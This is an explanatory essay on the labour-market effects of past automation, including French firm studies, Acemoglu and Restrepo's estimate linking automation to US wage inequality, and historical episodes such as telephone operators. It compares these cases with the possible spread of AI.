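Evidence from individual firms looks more favourable to the optimistic argument. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that French manufacturers that automated more went on to sell more, charge somewhat lower prices and employ more people, including unskilled factory workers.

The extra sales may have come from rivals. Suppose a firm with 100 workers automates, cuts its price and grows to 120, while its rivals shrink from 300 workers to 270. A study of that firm alone would show 20 new jobs, but the industry has lost ten. Another French study, by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, found this pattern for robots. Firms that adopted them hired more people, their competitors cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell.

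Aghion and colleagues found industry-wide job gains only in industries that compete with foreign firms. French factories may have won orders that would have gone to factories abroad, in which case some of the lost jobs were in other countries. Countries cannot all gain jobs this way at once. Buyers gain from the lower price wherever the firm is, so the French evidence supports the argument's claim about prices better than its claim about jobs.

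### Automation and American wage inequality

The largest claim about past automation is that it caused most of the rise in American wage inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attribute 50–70% of the changes in the wage structure since 1980 to automation, in which they include software and other specialised machinery as well as robots. Schneider and Vipond (2023) also report this figure in *The Past and Future of Work*.

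Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. They estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over, based on how many of its members did routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income had fallen. Groups that had lost more tasks, such as men without a high-school diploma, had much slower wage growth.

The percentage concerns pay differences between groups. It doesn't mean that automation lowered the average wage or that it explains pay differences within a group. If one group's pay rose 40% and another's stayed the same, automation could explain most of the gap either by holding back the second group or by helping the first.

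The estimate of 50–70% is open to other objections too. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for several other causes of a falling labour share, but these are hard to separate from automation when they affect the same industries. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that such a broad study can't easily isolate one technology, or distinguish workers who lost their jobs from younger ones who never got them. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz put more weight on education, arguing that the pay gap between graduates and other workers widens when demand for graduates grows faster than supply. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no harm to local wages or employment from computers and other information technology, which suggests that the effect depends on what a machine does. The link between automation and inequality seems well supported, but the estimate is less secure.

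### How the episodes compare with AI

| | What became cheaper | Who lost pay or work | For how long | What newcomers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery | Food | Farm labourers, tenants and small farmers | Several generations | Took jobs in towns |
| Electric light | Light, by far more than indices show | Nordhaus did not study this | – | – |
| Dial telephones | Nothing, as rates usually rose | Operators, especially those over 25 | At least ten years | Office and restaurant work |
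| Cash machines | Running a bank branch | Few tellers until about 2010 | – | Could still become tellers for about twenty years |
| Industrial robots in the US | Perhaps factory goods | Factory workers and people who served them | Wages still lower in 2014 | Unclear |

Like these technologies, AI takes over particular tasks and does the most harm to people whose work consists mostly of those tasks. As with the telephone, the loss may fall on a group too small to show up in national unemployment figures.

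AI differs from earlier automation in how many occupations it could affect at once. Telephone operators were 2% of working women, and the robots installed in America by 2007 amounted to one for every thousand workers. Schneider and Vipond argue that only the first Industrial Revolution may have displaced people on the scale that AI developers have in mind, and that research limited to the last fifty years could mislead. Mechanising a smaller industry could also leave its workers behind. When machines took over British bootmaking in the nineteenth century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000 appeared, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new ones.

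Feigenbaum and Gross are more hopeful, partly because telephone operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today probably will. Each city switched overnight, but the whole network took about sixty years because AT&T had to install new equipment in every exchange. AI needs data centres, but a firm that already has computers can start using it without rebuilding its offices. If the cost of a given AI ability keeps falling several-fold a year, the slow spread of automation that protected many operators and most farmers may not happen again.

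People entering the workforce may also have fewer other jobs to choose from. Tractors and telephone switches each did only one kind of work, so farmers' children could work in factories and women who would have been operators could become typists. AI can already do much of the office work that once employed people from other occupations, and it may learn new tasks as quickly as employers create them. Care, building and other hands-on jobs are still harder for it, but office workers who move into them may have to accept lower pay, as the youngest women did when they went to work in restaurants.
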